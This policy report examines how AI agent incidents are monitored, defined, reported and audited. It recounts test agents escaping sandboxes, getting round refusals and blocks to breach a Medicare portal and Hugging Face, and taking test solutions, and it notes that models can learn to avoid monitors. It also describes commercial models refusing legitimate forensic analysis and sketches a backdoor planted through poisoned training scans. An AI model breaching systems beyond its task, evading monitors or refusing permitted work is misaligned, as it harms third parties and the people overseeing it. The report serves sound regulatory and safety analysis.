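Both guidance documents are voluntary, and the AI Act's monitoring duties largely do not apply to testing. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Anthropic meant its exercises to be simulations, so an accidental internet connection would probably not make them tests of that kind.

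Article 55 provides a better basis for covering tests of the most capable general-purpose models. It requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use. The Commission could argue that these risks include what a model does to outsiders during a test. A provider could respond that Article 2 excludes such tests, at least for a model not yet on the market. Signatories to the EU Code of Practice would find that argument harder to make, because the Code's Safety and Security chapter covers the entire model lifecycle.

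ETSI's standard is also unclear on testing. It covers commercial developers, but it puts the logging requirement in the maintenance phase and addresses it to operators. Its requirement for separate development environments applies earlier, but ETSI justifies that separation as a way to keep non-public training data inside and does not mention keeping an agent away from other people's systems.

California's SB 53 also applies to models before release. It requires large developers to cover, in their frameworks, catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. But none of the incidents that Anthropic and AISI disclosed was close to the law's threshold for a catastrophe, and the law doesn't specify which logs to keep.

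Australia may go further. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that on 10 November the government announced plans to require security controls "across all stages of development and deployment", which would include testing. The government has not yet published a draft law, a start date or the thresholds for deciding which companies are covered. For now, none of these laws clearly requires a developer to monitor its model's behaviour during testing.

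One reason not to regulate testing is that it helps developers and public institutes discover dangers before release. If rules made tests slow or unrealistic, some dangers might emerge only after release. AISI, for example, gave its agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. A university group that studies a small model on an isolated computer also has little need for a regulator's logging rules.

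Testers often switch off the finished product's safeguards, so a test can be more dangerous than ordinary use. The outside organisations in these cases had not agreed to take part, and some did not know anything had happened. Anthropic itself now argues that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system in which its models run. Lawmakers could base the monitoring duty on what an agent can reach, as the Australian guidance does, and exempt isolated experiments. A model with open internet access and no filters would then need live monitoring whether or not it was on sale.

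### The costs of keeping watch

Monitoring at this scale is expensive. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, a first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At five minutes each, human reviewers would have needed about 770,000 hours, or more than 380 years of full-time work for one person. Large developers therefore have to use AI to monitor AI, even though a model's reasoning can mislead the reviewer. A small company may be unable to afford either kind of review, which is a good reason to require less of small companies whose systems cannot act outside their own networks.

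Logging also intrudes on privacy. Chatbot logs may contain medical questions or confidential work, and a recruitment tool's logs contain details of people who never chose to use it. Investigators want to keep everything in case they need it later, but data-protection law generally bars companies from keeping personal data longer than necessary.

Test records should raise fewer privacy problems. Anthropic's evaluation systems had no access to customer data, for example, so keeping the transcripts for several years would normally expose few people. But a transcript of a real intrusion, like those in the incidents, may contain the victim's credentials or its users' data, and may show other attackers how to get in. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript but said in July that it could not yet publish the others without putting the affected organisations at risk.

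A developer that keeps such records therefore has to protect them almost as carefully as the systems they describe. It could store them outside the test environment, so that an agent cannot alter them, and limit who can read them. It could also delete personal data it no longer needs while keeping the record of what the model did. In serious cases, an outside investigator would still need access to the full transcripts. Anthropic's agreement with METR allows this access and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators.

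## How incidents must be handled and reported

When monitoring reveals an incident, a company has to handle it by stopping the agent, keeping the evidence, repairing the damage and deciding when it is safe to restart. It also has to report the incident, which means deciding whom to tell and how soon. A company can do one of these much better than the other. In September 2026 OpenAI sent Australian officials a fairly precise account of how its agent had got into a government website, but the email arrived 84 days after the event.

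### What counts as a control incident

The main official guidance on handling incidents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA released on 16 October 2026. They wrote it for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but say it may also suit companies that deploy such agents. All ten practices are voluntary. According to ExecutiveGov, the agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order tells them to use that term for AI.

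The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These policies, controls or measures must serve to define the task or ensure human oversight, and they can be implicit. For example, if a company asks an agent to draft letters to suppliers, the agent breaches an implicit limit if it sends them and agrees to new prices. An event can be a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

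"Uninstructed" excludes anything the agent did at the direction of its operator or an adversary, so the agencies treat actions that result from a prompt injection or a planted backdoor as instructed. Such an attack may still be a cybersecurity incident, which older guidance covers. The agencies explain that an information system is the target of a cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source of a control incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without being told to.

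The distinction fills a gap that developers had pointed out. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing federal definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The distinction also separates problems with different remedies. After a prompt injection, a company needs to stop hostile text from reaching the agent or limit what the agent can do with it. If the agent broke its limits unprompted, the company may also have to change how it trains the model.

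TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the co-founder of a security company, calls the exclusion a blind spot. The organisation whose server an agent has entered suffers the same damage in both cases and usually cannot tell them apart. The developer may not be able to either until it has read everything the agent read. The definition is therefore useful for counting and comparing incidents after an investigation, but poorly suited to deciding whether to shut an agent down or warn a victim.

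### From preparation to restart

The ten practices fall into five stages, which the agencies want organisations to revisit continuously. National Law Review summarises them in detail.

| Stage | Practices | Examples of what the agencies recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Organisational and staff readiness | Only the access a task needs; a strict list of permitted network addresses; severity scores; drills |
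| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Testing and protecting the monitors | Watching the model, its software, the host machine and the network; keeping logs out of agents' reach |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown and mitigation | Preserving weights and logs; pausing similar agents; revoking credentials |
| Recover | 7. Checking containment before a restart | Rebuilding from trusted copies; replaying the incident against the new controls |
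| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Sharing timelines and transcripts with victims; reporting near-misses |

Much of this is ordinary incident response, and the agencies say they built on NIST's existing frameworks. But they also tell developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. Under that assumption, an agent will use a forgotten open port that a human intruder might overlook. As in the OECD's advice on response plans, developers should set out their responses to defined scenarios beforehand. They should also build the means to enforce those responses automatically.

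What a model writes about itself is hard to trust. Under the guidance, developers should therefore keep records of the actions their controls rejected as well as those that succeeded, because the rejected ones show what the agent was trying to do. People should verify the key facts, and any model that helps should come from a different family from the one under investigation. Developers should also check similar agents, which may have taken part or exploited the same weakness.

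Recovery is hardest when the incident happened during training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks and adjusts its weights so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. If an agent completed its task by breaking into a server and the developer resumed the run, the training could reinforce the break-in. If the developer instead penalised every break-in that a monitor caught, the model may learn to avoid the monitor. The agencies therefore recommend "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes later misconduct harder to detect. They do not give a tested method for achieving this.

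Pausing every similar agent can be expensive, and a developer that cannot tell how far a problem extends may have to stop far more than necessary. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns of this in its approach to incident response. It says older frameworks deal poorly with decisions whose reasons nobody can observe, and wants organisations to assess how well they can see inside a system and contain part of it.

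The agencies give less help to companies that use agents, and very little to third parties whose systems an agent enters. Developers should revoke the credentials they control, so a victim must find and cancel any others itself. TechRadar's contributor notes that the monitoring layers leave out identity, meaning the accounts, tokens and permissions through which a deployed agent acts. His company sells security services, so he has an interest in the subject, but the omission matters because the victim's own logs are evidence that was not written by the agent.

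NIST plans to address some of these gaps. After a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, it decided to update its core incident guidance, SP 800-61. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, one part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

### What a report should contain

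Incident reports are much more useful if organisations describe the same things in the same way, so the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. Its 29 criteria cover matters such as the harm, the people affected, the economic setting, the data, the model and the task. Only seven are mandatory, so someone who knows just the basic facts can still file a report. The framework creates no duty to report and sets no deadline, and governments can adopt the criteria while keeping their own laws on who must report and when.

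The OECD distinguishes an incident, in which an AI system caused harm, from a hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm. If an agent escapes its test environment but is caught before it damages anything, the US agencies would call this a control incident, while the OECD would probably call it a hazard. Anyone combining figures from both sources would have to reclassify the cases first.

The OECD also runs a public monitor of incidents and hazards, based on international news. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues that the monitor is useful but cannot serve as a technical record of failures found in private tests, because these seldom reach the news. The article proposes a short standard record for agents that would list the original task and tools, what the agent did beyond the task, the evidence, how the action was detected and contained, its effects on others,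 and the conditions for restarting. The record would separate what investigators observed from their theories about what the agent intended.

CISA has taken a similar approach to ordinary cyberattacks. It revised its reporting form in November 2026 to use terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, so that its analysts can see when attacks on different organisations may be connected. Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026) reports an estimate of 30 minutes to complete the form, including time to gather the information. Most organisations can choose whether to report.

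### The legal deadlines

Several laws set deadlines, and most of them count the time from when somebody becomes aware of the incident rather than from when it happened.

| Text | What triggers the duty | Who receives the report | Deadline | When time starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware |
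| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident involving the signatory's model | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2, 10 or 15 for other harms | The signatory becomes aware of the model's involvement |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Attackers exploit a vulnerability in the manufacturer's product, or a severe incident affects its security | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller notification, then a final report | The manufacturer becomes aware |
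| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from tampered or stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception of the developer by its model | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Largely the same events as in California | New state office | 72 hours | The developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident occurred |
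| India, 2022 directions | Listed cyber incidents, including unauthorised access and attacks on AI systems | CERT-In | 6 hours | The organisation notices the incident or someone brings it to its notice |
| China, 2025 incident-reporting measures | A network incident officially graded "relatively major" or worse | Provincial cyberspace authority, for most operators | 4 hours; 1 for critical infrastructure | The network's operator discovers the incident |

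The United States will probably add a federal reporting deadline in early 2027. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, larger companies in 16 critical sectors will have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA. The company whose systems are affected must make the report, and the 72 hours will start when it reasonably believes the incident has occurred.

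The laws differ more in which incidents must be reported than in how quickly. India's directions cover unauthorised access even if no one is hurt. California allows 60 times as long as India, but requires a report only in rare and extreme cases. Article 73 of the EU AI Act will have no practical effect until the Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems start. The reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026.

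### The Medicare portal

An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending when it breached the Australian government website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent found a way around blocks on certain information. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

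Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct the timeline. The breach took place on 18 June US time, which was early on 19 June in Australia. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded it after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". At 2.42 am on 10 September, Australian time, OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check.

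None of the deadlines in the table applied to this event, which took place in Australia. The next table applies them hypothetically, assuming that OpenAI learned of the breach on 12 August, the latest date consistent with the documents.

| Text | Last day to report | Would these facts have triggered it? |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2025 measures | 12 August | Probably not: the duty falls on the operator of the attacked network, and the damage was small |
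| India, 2022 directions | 12 August | Yes, as unauthorised access, though the duty fits Services Australia more clearly than OpenAI |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 13 August for the warning, 15 August for the notification | No: the flaw was in the government's portal, not in an OpenAI product |
| New York, RAISE Act | 15 August | No: nobody was hurt and there was no catastrophic risk |
| EU Code of Practice | 17 August | Arguably: the model carried out a cyberattack, but it may not have been "serious" |
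| AI Act, Article 73 | 27 August | No: the agent was not a high-risk system and caused none of the listed harms |
| California, SB 53 | 27 August | No, for the same reasons as in New York |

OpenAI would have missed all of these deadlines. But of the laws written specifically for AI, only the duties behind the EU Code might have required it to report the breach. The Indian rule would have required a report because it covers intrusions in general and has a low threshold. The breach was clearly a control incident under the US agencies' definition, since the agent overrode a refusal without being told to. The agencies advise developers to notify the parties whose systems an agent has compromised, but this advice is not legally binding.

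For the first 55 of the 84 days, OpenAI had not recorded the breach, so a deadline that runs from awareness would not have helped. Only better monitoring could have shortened that period. For the other 29 days, OpenAI had recorded the breach but the Australian government had not heard of it. A legal deadline could have removed almost all of that delay. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), an unsigned blog post that cites OpenAI's account, reports that the company had wanted to finish its investigation first and now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. To prevent such delays, several of the laws require a quick warning and allow the details to follow.

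A reporting rule would also have had to name the right recipient. A report to California's emergency office or the EU's AI Office would not have alerted Services Australia that its server needed repair. Even a prompt warning can be read late and passed on slowly. If India's six-hour rule had applied to Services Australia from the moment OpenAI's email arrived, the deadline would have passed more than a day before anyone read the email. Word took nine days from the email's arrival to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay but also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

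### What the Hugging Face disclosure led to

OpenAI found the Medicare breach because of an earlier incident. In July, it was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 real software vulnerabilities, with its safeguards against hacking switched off. According to Mondaq's *Your AI Vendor’s Test Just Broke Containment* (2026), the models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service for downloading software. They then broke into Hugging Face and took test solutions from its database. OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July.

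No law required OpenAI to publish that account, and other people could use it almost at once. OpenAI told the supplier of the faulty software about the flaw so that the supplier could protect its other customers. Anthropic began searching its own test records two days later. OpenAI began the wider review that uncovered the Medicare breach. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* adds that Irregular, which runs tests for several developers, traced its customers' separate disclosures to the same fault in one test scenario. A regulator that had received each case separately, under a different description, might have taken much longer to connect them.

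Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, and the records showed that the campaign had touched four accounts on four outside services. The commercial AI models its staff wanted to use for the investigation refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards treated the forensic work as hacking. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines. Knowing this, other security teams can arrange such a model before they need one.

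The case is weaker evidence that developers will disclose bad news voluntarily, because OpenAI could expect somebody to trace the attack to its models eventually. According to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*, Hugging Face had already detected and announced the attack, though without detailing OpenAI's role. Services Australia, by contrast, had noticed nothing, and OpenAI took four weeks to write to it.

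### Compulsory reports or confidential sharing

Supporters of compulsory reporting can point out that the developer is often the only party that knows about an intrusion. The Indian Express reports that in one of the Indian intrusions, an agent researching material from an American company reached sensitive information at an IT company near Delhi that had once worked for the American company. In another, agents found passwords that an Indian business had stored as plain text. The businesses learned of the intrusions, and so had reason to change their passwords, only because OpenAI and Anthropic told the authorities.

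Evidence can also be lost when notification is delayed. TechRadar's contributor notes that many organisations keep logs for 90 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. By then, a victim that kept logs for only 90 days might have deleted the ones it needed to investigate. Participants in NIST's workshop wanted stronger notification clauses in contracts between vendors and customers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, but such clauses wouldn't help a stranger whose server an agent enters, because the stranger has no contract with the developer. Gold's *What went wrong* (2026) compares AI tests with experiments on dangerous viruses, which biologists conduct under strict rules to prevent escapes.

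The best argument for confidential sharing is that a reporting deadline that starts on discovery, with a penalty for missing it, makes it risky for a company to look for incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic searched enormous archives of old test runs without any legal duty, and each case they found embarrassed them. If each discovery had also started a six-hour deadline, their lawyers might have advised a narrower search. Near-misses would be the most likely to stay hidden, because they have no victim who might reveal them later.

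Confidentiality also keeps technical detail from attackers until the owner has repaired the flaw. The US agencies suggest that developers first meet their legal duties, then voluntarily send AI-specific information, including details of near-misses, to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. They want those reports to explain what the agent did without authorisation, as well as which systems it compromised.

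These arguments mostly concern different kinds of report, so a government could accept both. Telling the owner of a compromised system takes one email, and the owner cannot protect itself until it is told. That makes a short compulsory deadline easy to justify, whatever the severity. Explaining why the agent misbehaved takes weeks, and the explanation may turn out to be wrong. Developers are also more likely to be candid if they can send it in confidence. The problem of incentives remains, but lawmakers could reduce it by requiring developers to monitor tests and by being more lenient with developers who find and report incidents themselves. The Vanguard USA reports on a narrower proposal, a US Senate bill that would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents.

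Existing figures cannot show whether mandatory reporting discourages companies from looking for incidents. A TechRadar contributor counts roughly 30 disclosed cases of unauthorised actions at four developers between July and October 2026, but thinks the true number is probably over 80. To test such estimates, an independent auditor could search the same archive as the developer without seeing the developer's results. Suppose the developer found 40 incidents and the auditor found 30, including 24 that the developer had also found. The developer would have caught 80% of the auditor's incidents. If it caught the same share of all incidents, the total would be about 50 (40 ÷ 0.8). The real total could be higher, because hard-to-find incidents tend to escape both searches.

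Auditors could repeat the exercise before and after a reporting law takes effect, and compare developers the law covers with those it does not. For each incident, they would need to know when it happened, when the developer discovered it and when the victim learned of it. If developers still found the same share of the incidents that auditors found, and victims learned of them sooner, the case for compulsory reporting would be strong. If developers found a smaller share, the fear that deadlines discourage searching would be justified. New York's law will be a poor test because its triggers are too narrow to have covered the Medicare breach.

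## Who answers when security fails

Once the victims of an incident know what happened, they need to know who must put it right. That is often unclear, because one company may have supplied the training data, another trained the model, and a third used it. The OECD expects each company to answer for its own part, ETSI lists tasks for each role, and the EU's AI Act places most duties on one company, the provider.

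### The OECD's three degrees of involvement

Under Principle 1.5 of the OECD Recommendation, everyone with an active role in an AI system's lifecycle should be accountable for its proper functioning, to an extent that depends on their role, the context and the state of the art. They should keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable so that people can analyse the system's outputs and answer inquiries. They should also manage risks continuously in every phase, and cooperate with suppliers and users where appropriate.

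This principle can make several companies accountable for the same system, but it does not say how to divide responsibility among them. The OECD's due diligence guidance divides it according to how closely each company is involved in the harm.

A company causes harm when its own activities produce it, and should then stop and provide a remedy. A company contributes to harm when its activities combine with someone else's to produce it, or when they help or encourage another company to cause it. The contribution must be substantial. The company should end it, remedy its share of the harm, and use its influence over business partners ("leverage") to reduce the remaining risk. A company is directly linked to harm when a business partner causes it and the harm is connected to the company's own products, services or operations. That company should use its leverage, for example by putting security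 terms in contracts or threatening to end the relationship, but the OECD does not expect it to provide the remedy itself.

In the OECD's examples, whether a seller contributes to harm depends partly on whether it could have foreseen the harm. A company contributes if it sells workplace surveillance software without sufficient safeguards to an employer with a bad record, which then uses it against union organisers. It does not contribute if a university obtains the same software for research and then monitors its own staff without their informed consent, because the company had no reason to expect this. A company that is only directly linked to a supplier's harm may come to contribute to it if it keeps buying from the supplier and does nothing about the problem.

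### Roles in EN 304 223 and the AI Act

ETSI EN 304 223 divides the people and organisations around an AI system into five groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system, and system operators build it into an organisation's infrastructure or maintain it. Data custodians control data permissions and integrity. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system, and "affected entities" covers some others. One organisation can have several roles, so a hospital that builds and runs its own diagnostic tool is both a developer and a system operator.

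The AI Act distinguishes mainly between the provider, which puts a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 25, in the version on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, lists three ways in which another company can become the provider of a high-risk system:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
2. It makes a substantial modification, and the system remains high-risk.
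3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must cooperate with the new provider. Since the Omnibus amendments, this cooperation has included supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving technical access for testing. The original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

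Companies may find it hard to tell when a modification is substantial. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) lists the term among core concepts that the Act leaves undefined or defines unclearly. The AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

### A poisoned dataset in a hospital

Suppose a supplier sells 200,000 labelled chest scans to a software developer. One of the supplier's employees has secretly added 300 scans that train a model to report no tumour whenever a small mark appears in the corner. The developer trains a diagnostic tool on the data, and a hospital buys the tool after Article 15 of the AI Act starts to apply to AI in medical devices in August 2028. A new scanner at the hospital happens to print a similar mark, and the tool misses tumours in 40 patients.

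| | OECD guidance | ETSI EN 304 223 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Contributes to the harm and should remedy its share | Probably a data custodian, which must check and protect the data | No direct duty; may answer to the developer under their contract |
| Developer | Contributes if it skipped sensible checks; otherwise directly linked | Must check the data, assess the supplier and test the tool | As provider, must meet Article 15 wherever the data came from |
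| Hospital | Probably directly linked at first; contributes if it ignores doctors' warnings | As system operator, must test the tool before use | As deployer, must follow the instructions, monitor the tool and suspend use if it has reason to see a risk |

Under the OECD guidance, the patients could be left without a remedy if the supplier went out of business. If the developer and the hospital had both been careful, they would count only as "directly linked" to the harm. The OECD would expect them to put pressure on the supplier, but the supplier would no longer exist. The guidance also says that one company's responsibility should not be shifted to others.

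All three organisations could conform to the ETSI standard and still miss the poisoned scans. Their checks have no pass threshold, and testing on scans without the mark in the corner would not reveal the backdoor. ETSI requires records of origin for public training data but only recommends them for purchased data such as these scans. It also only recommends that developers and operators support end-users and affected entities after an incident. The patients may not belong to either group, because they do not use the tool and ETSI defines affected entities as those "not directly affected" by an AI system or decisions based on its outputs. This wording may be a drafting mistake, but read literally it excludes someone whose diagnosis depended on the tool.

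Responsibility is clearest under the AI Act, because the developer cannot blame its supplier for its own failure to meet Article 15. But the article requires measures against poisoning only "where appropriate", so a developer that took reasonable precautions may not have breached it. The supplier has no direct duty under the Act to keep its data clean. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies its models, tools, services, components or processes, but does not mention data. A regulator could argue that a dataset is a component, or that labelling scans is a service, but a careful developer would still put data security in the contract.

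If the hospital retrained the tool on its own scans before using it, and this counted as a substantial modification, the hospital would become the provider and would be responsible for a backdoor that was already there when it bought the tool. The developer would have to disclose the failure modes it knew about, but these would not include the backdoor.

Another gap arises when a company adapts a general-purpose model. Modest fine-tuning does not usually make the company the model's provider, and CMS's *General-purpose AI models* cites an indicative threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that below this threshold neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines specify who must ensure that the changes comply. The original provider may not know about the changes, and the company that made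 them has no duty as a model provider. If the company puts the model in a high-risk system, it must still meet Article 15 as the provider of that system.

### Officers, employees and courts

Naming a senior officer as responsible for security makes it harder for a company to claim that no one was responsible for a failure. The OECD suggests that senior management oversee due diligence on AI and that the board take responsibility for responsible conduct more broadly. ETSI notes that senior leaders have responsibilities for protecting staff and infrastructure, but none of its provisions requires a company to name a responsible officer.

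The law does not go much further. From December 2027, Article 17 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to set out the responsibilities of management and other staff. In Illinois, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) will require the largest developers to describe their internal governance in a published framework, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that they will also have to file statements listing their primary contacts. Officials can put questions to a primary contact, but that person need not be the one who decided how much to spend on security.

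Employees often know about a weakness before outsiders do, but may keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs. California already bars large developers from retaliating against staff in certain safety roles. Illinois will prohibit retaliation against people who report violations of its Act in good faith, and will require internal reporting processes, which StateScoop describes as confidential. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. The equivalent advice from the OECD and ETSI is voluntary.

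The American protections cover people who work for developers of the most advanced models. If someone labelling scans for the supplier had noticed the strange marks, neither state's AI law would have protected her, although general employment law might have.

Patients who want compensation would normally have to sue. A fine under the AI Act goes to public funds, and a National Contact Point cannot order anyone to pay. Illinois has ruled out private lawsuits based on SB 315, so only its Attorney General can enforce that law. Injured people there would have to rely on general law, such as negligence, and prove that a company had been careless. The hospital could sue the developer for breach of contract, but a patient has no contract with the developer.

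The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive gives injured people a more direct route to compensation. It covers software, does not require them to prove negligence, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Agent Liability EU's unsigned online *EU AI Act Article 25 Value Chain Responsibilities Guide* says the original developer of a defective system can still be liable when another company has become the provider under Article 25. The patients could therefore have a claim against the developer even if the hospital had retrained the tool. They would still have to show that the tool was defective and caused their injury, and the developer's training records might be essential evidence.

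### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind, after California's and New York's, and the first to require an annual audit by an independent third party. The bill passed the House by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to five. OpenAI endorsed it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

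The audit requirement applies to developers that build the most advanced models and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 but audits become compulsory a year later. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

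Outside checks are also compulsory in the EU for many medical devices, including the tool in the example, but under product-safety law. Signatories to the EU Code commit to external security reviews, but signing is voluntary. The use of outside auditors under the White House Accord is also voluntary. In India, CERT-In's guidelines recommend yearly audits for riskier systems, but the legal basis for this is unclear.

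Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a move from developers reporting on their own compliance to independent verification. An auditor can compare a developer's published promise with an access log that the public will never see. This is the best argument for audits, because many existing rules depend on what companies choose to disclose.

SB 315 requires an audit of the developer's compliance, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law closely follows California's SB 53, which lets developers choose their own level of security. If a developer promised only to review access to its weights once a year, an auditor could accurately find full compliance even though the weights might still be easy to steal.

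### Who audits, who pays and what they see

Few people know how to attack and defend the systems that hold a leading model, and many of them have probably worked for a developer or sold services to one. According to the governor's office, Illinois's auditors must have no financial conflicts of interest. A strict reading of that rule would leave very few qualified auditors, while a loose one would let a developer's regular security contractor audit its own work. During the bill's passage, legislators clarified the auditors' qualifications after Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency raised concerns.

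AB 1405, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol on a state register. The public could then see who carries out audits, and the state could remove auditors who behaved badly, but registration would not show that an auditor could find a hidden backdoor. A licensing scheme could add a test of competence, but somebody would first have to decide what an AI security auditor should know.

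In Illinois, the developer hires the auditor, so the company whose activities create the risk bears the cost and can choose someone who understands its systems. But the auditor has a reason to be lenient, because it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. The state could remove that incentive by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a common fund. Illinois already plans to charge large developers proportional fees to cover the cost of administering the Act, and it could collect money for the fund the same way. But officials would have to judge the auditors' expertise, and the state may have few people who can.

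Developers have good reasons to limit what auditors see. An auditor's notes on a weakness in the system that stores the weights would help a thief, and copies on the auditor's computers would be another target. But an auditor who sees only written policies cannot tell whether anyone follows them. SB 315 sets rules for access, how long to keep audit records and publishing results, and it exempts some information from disclosure under the state's freedom of information law. Legislators also added protocols for protecting proprietary information.

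A sensible compromise would let auditors examine logs and configurations on the developer's premises without taking copies. The public could read a summary of what the auditors tested, what they were refused access to and how many serious problems remained unresolved, while the technical details stayed with the developer and the state. If the summary left out the refusals, readers might assume a system was secure when the auditors had seen only part of it.

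Poor audits could do damage further down the supply chain. The OECD encourages companies to concentrate their due diligence on "control points", the few firms that many others depend on, partly because these firms are usually already audited. A hospital that relied on a developer's audit might reasonably do fewer checks of its own. If the auditor had missed the poisoned scans, every hospital that relied on the same audit would miss them too.

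### How to find out whether audits improve security

An outside team could test whether audits improve security by trying to break in before and after an audit. The results would be better evidence than the number of developers that pass, since a lenient auditor passes everyone. Illinois is a good place to start because its law will be in force for a year before audits begin. In 2027 a team could try to steal a dummy file from each developer that agreed to take part, then try again after the first audits.

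Developers may improve their security in 2028 for reasons other than the audits, such as enforcement in the EU or a serious theft. To isolate the effect of the audits, the state could draw lots to decide which developers have their first audit early in the year and which have it late, and repeat the break-in tests in between. Suppose eight developers took part, four were audited early, and exactly four improved. If the audits had no effect, the chance that those four would be the ones audited early is 1 in 70. With so few developers, a less clear-cut result would prove little.

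The state could also test the auditors. With a developer's consent, officials could plant 20 faults in its systems, such as a former contractor's account that still works, and count how many the auditor reports. They could compare auditors chosen by developers with auditors assigned by the state. If the assigned auditors reported 16 of the faults and the others nine, for example, legislators would have a strong reason to have the state assign auditors. A system becomes safer only when someone fixes its faults, so officials would also need to check how many of the real weaknesses found in each audit were still unfixed three months later.

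## Whether promises are kept and laws enforced

Neither voluntary promises nor the new laws have been tested for long. For now, most of the evidence on how developers behave comes from their own publications and from questions officials have recently begun to ask them. Compulsory audits will not begin in Illinois until 2028.

### The White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, including one to protect unreleased model weights. Apple made the same commitments in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined what the 16 companies had published about all eight commitments by the end of 2024.

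The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

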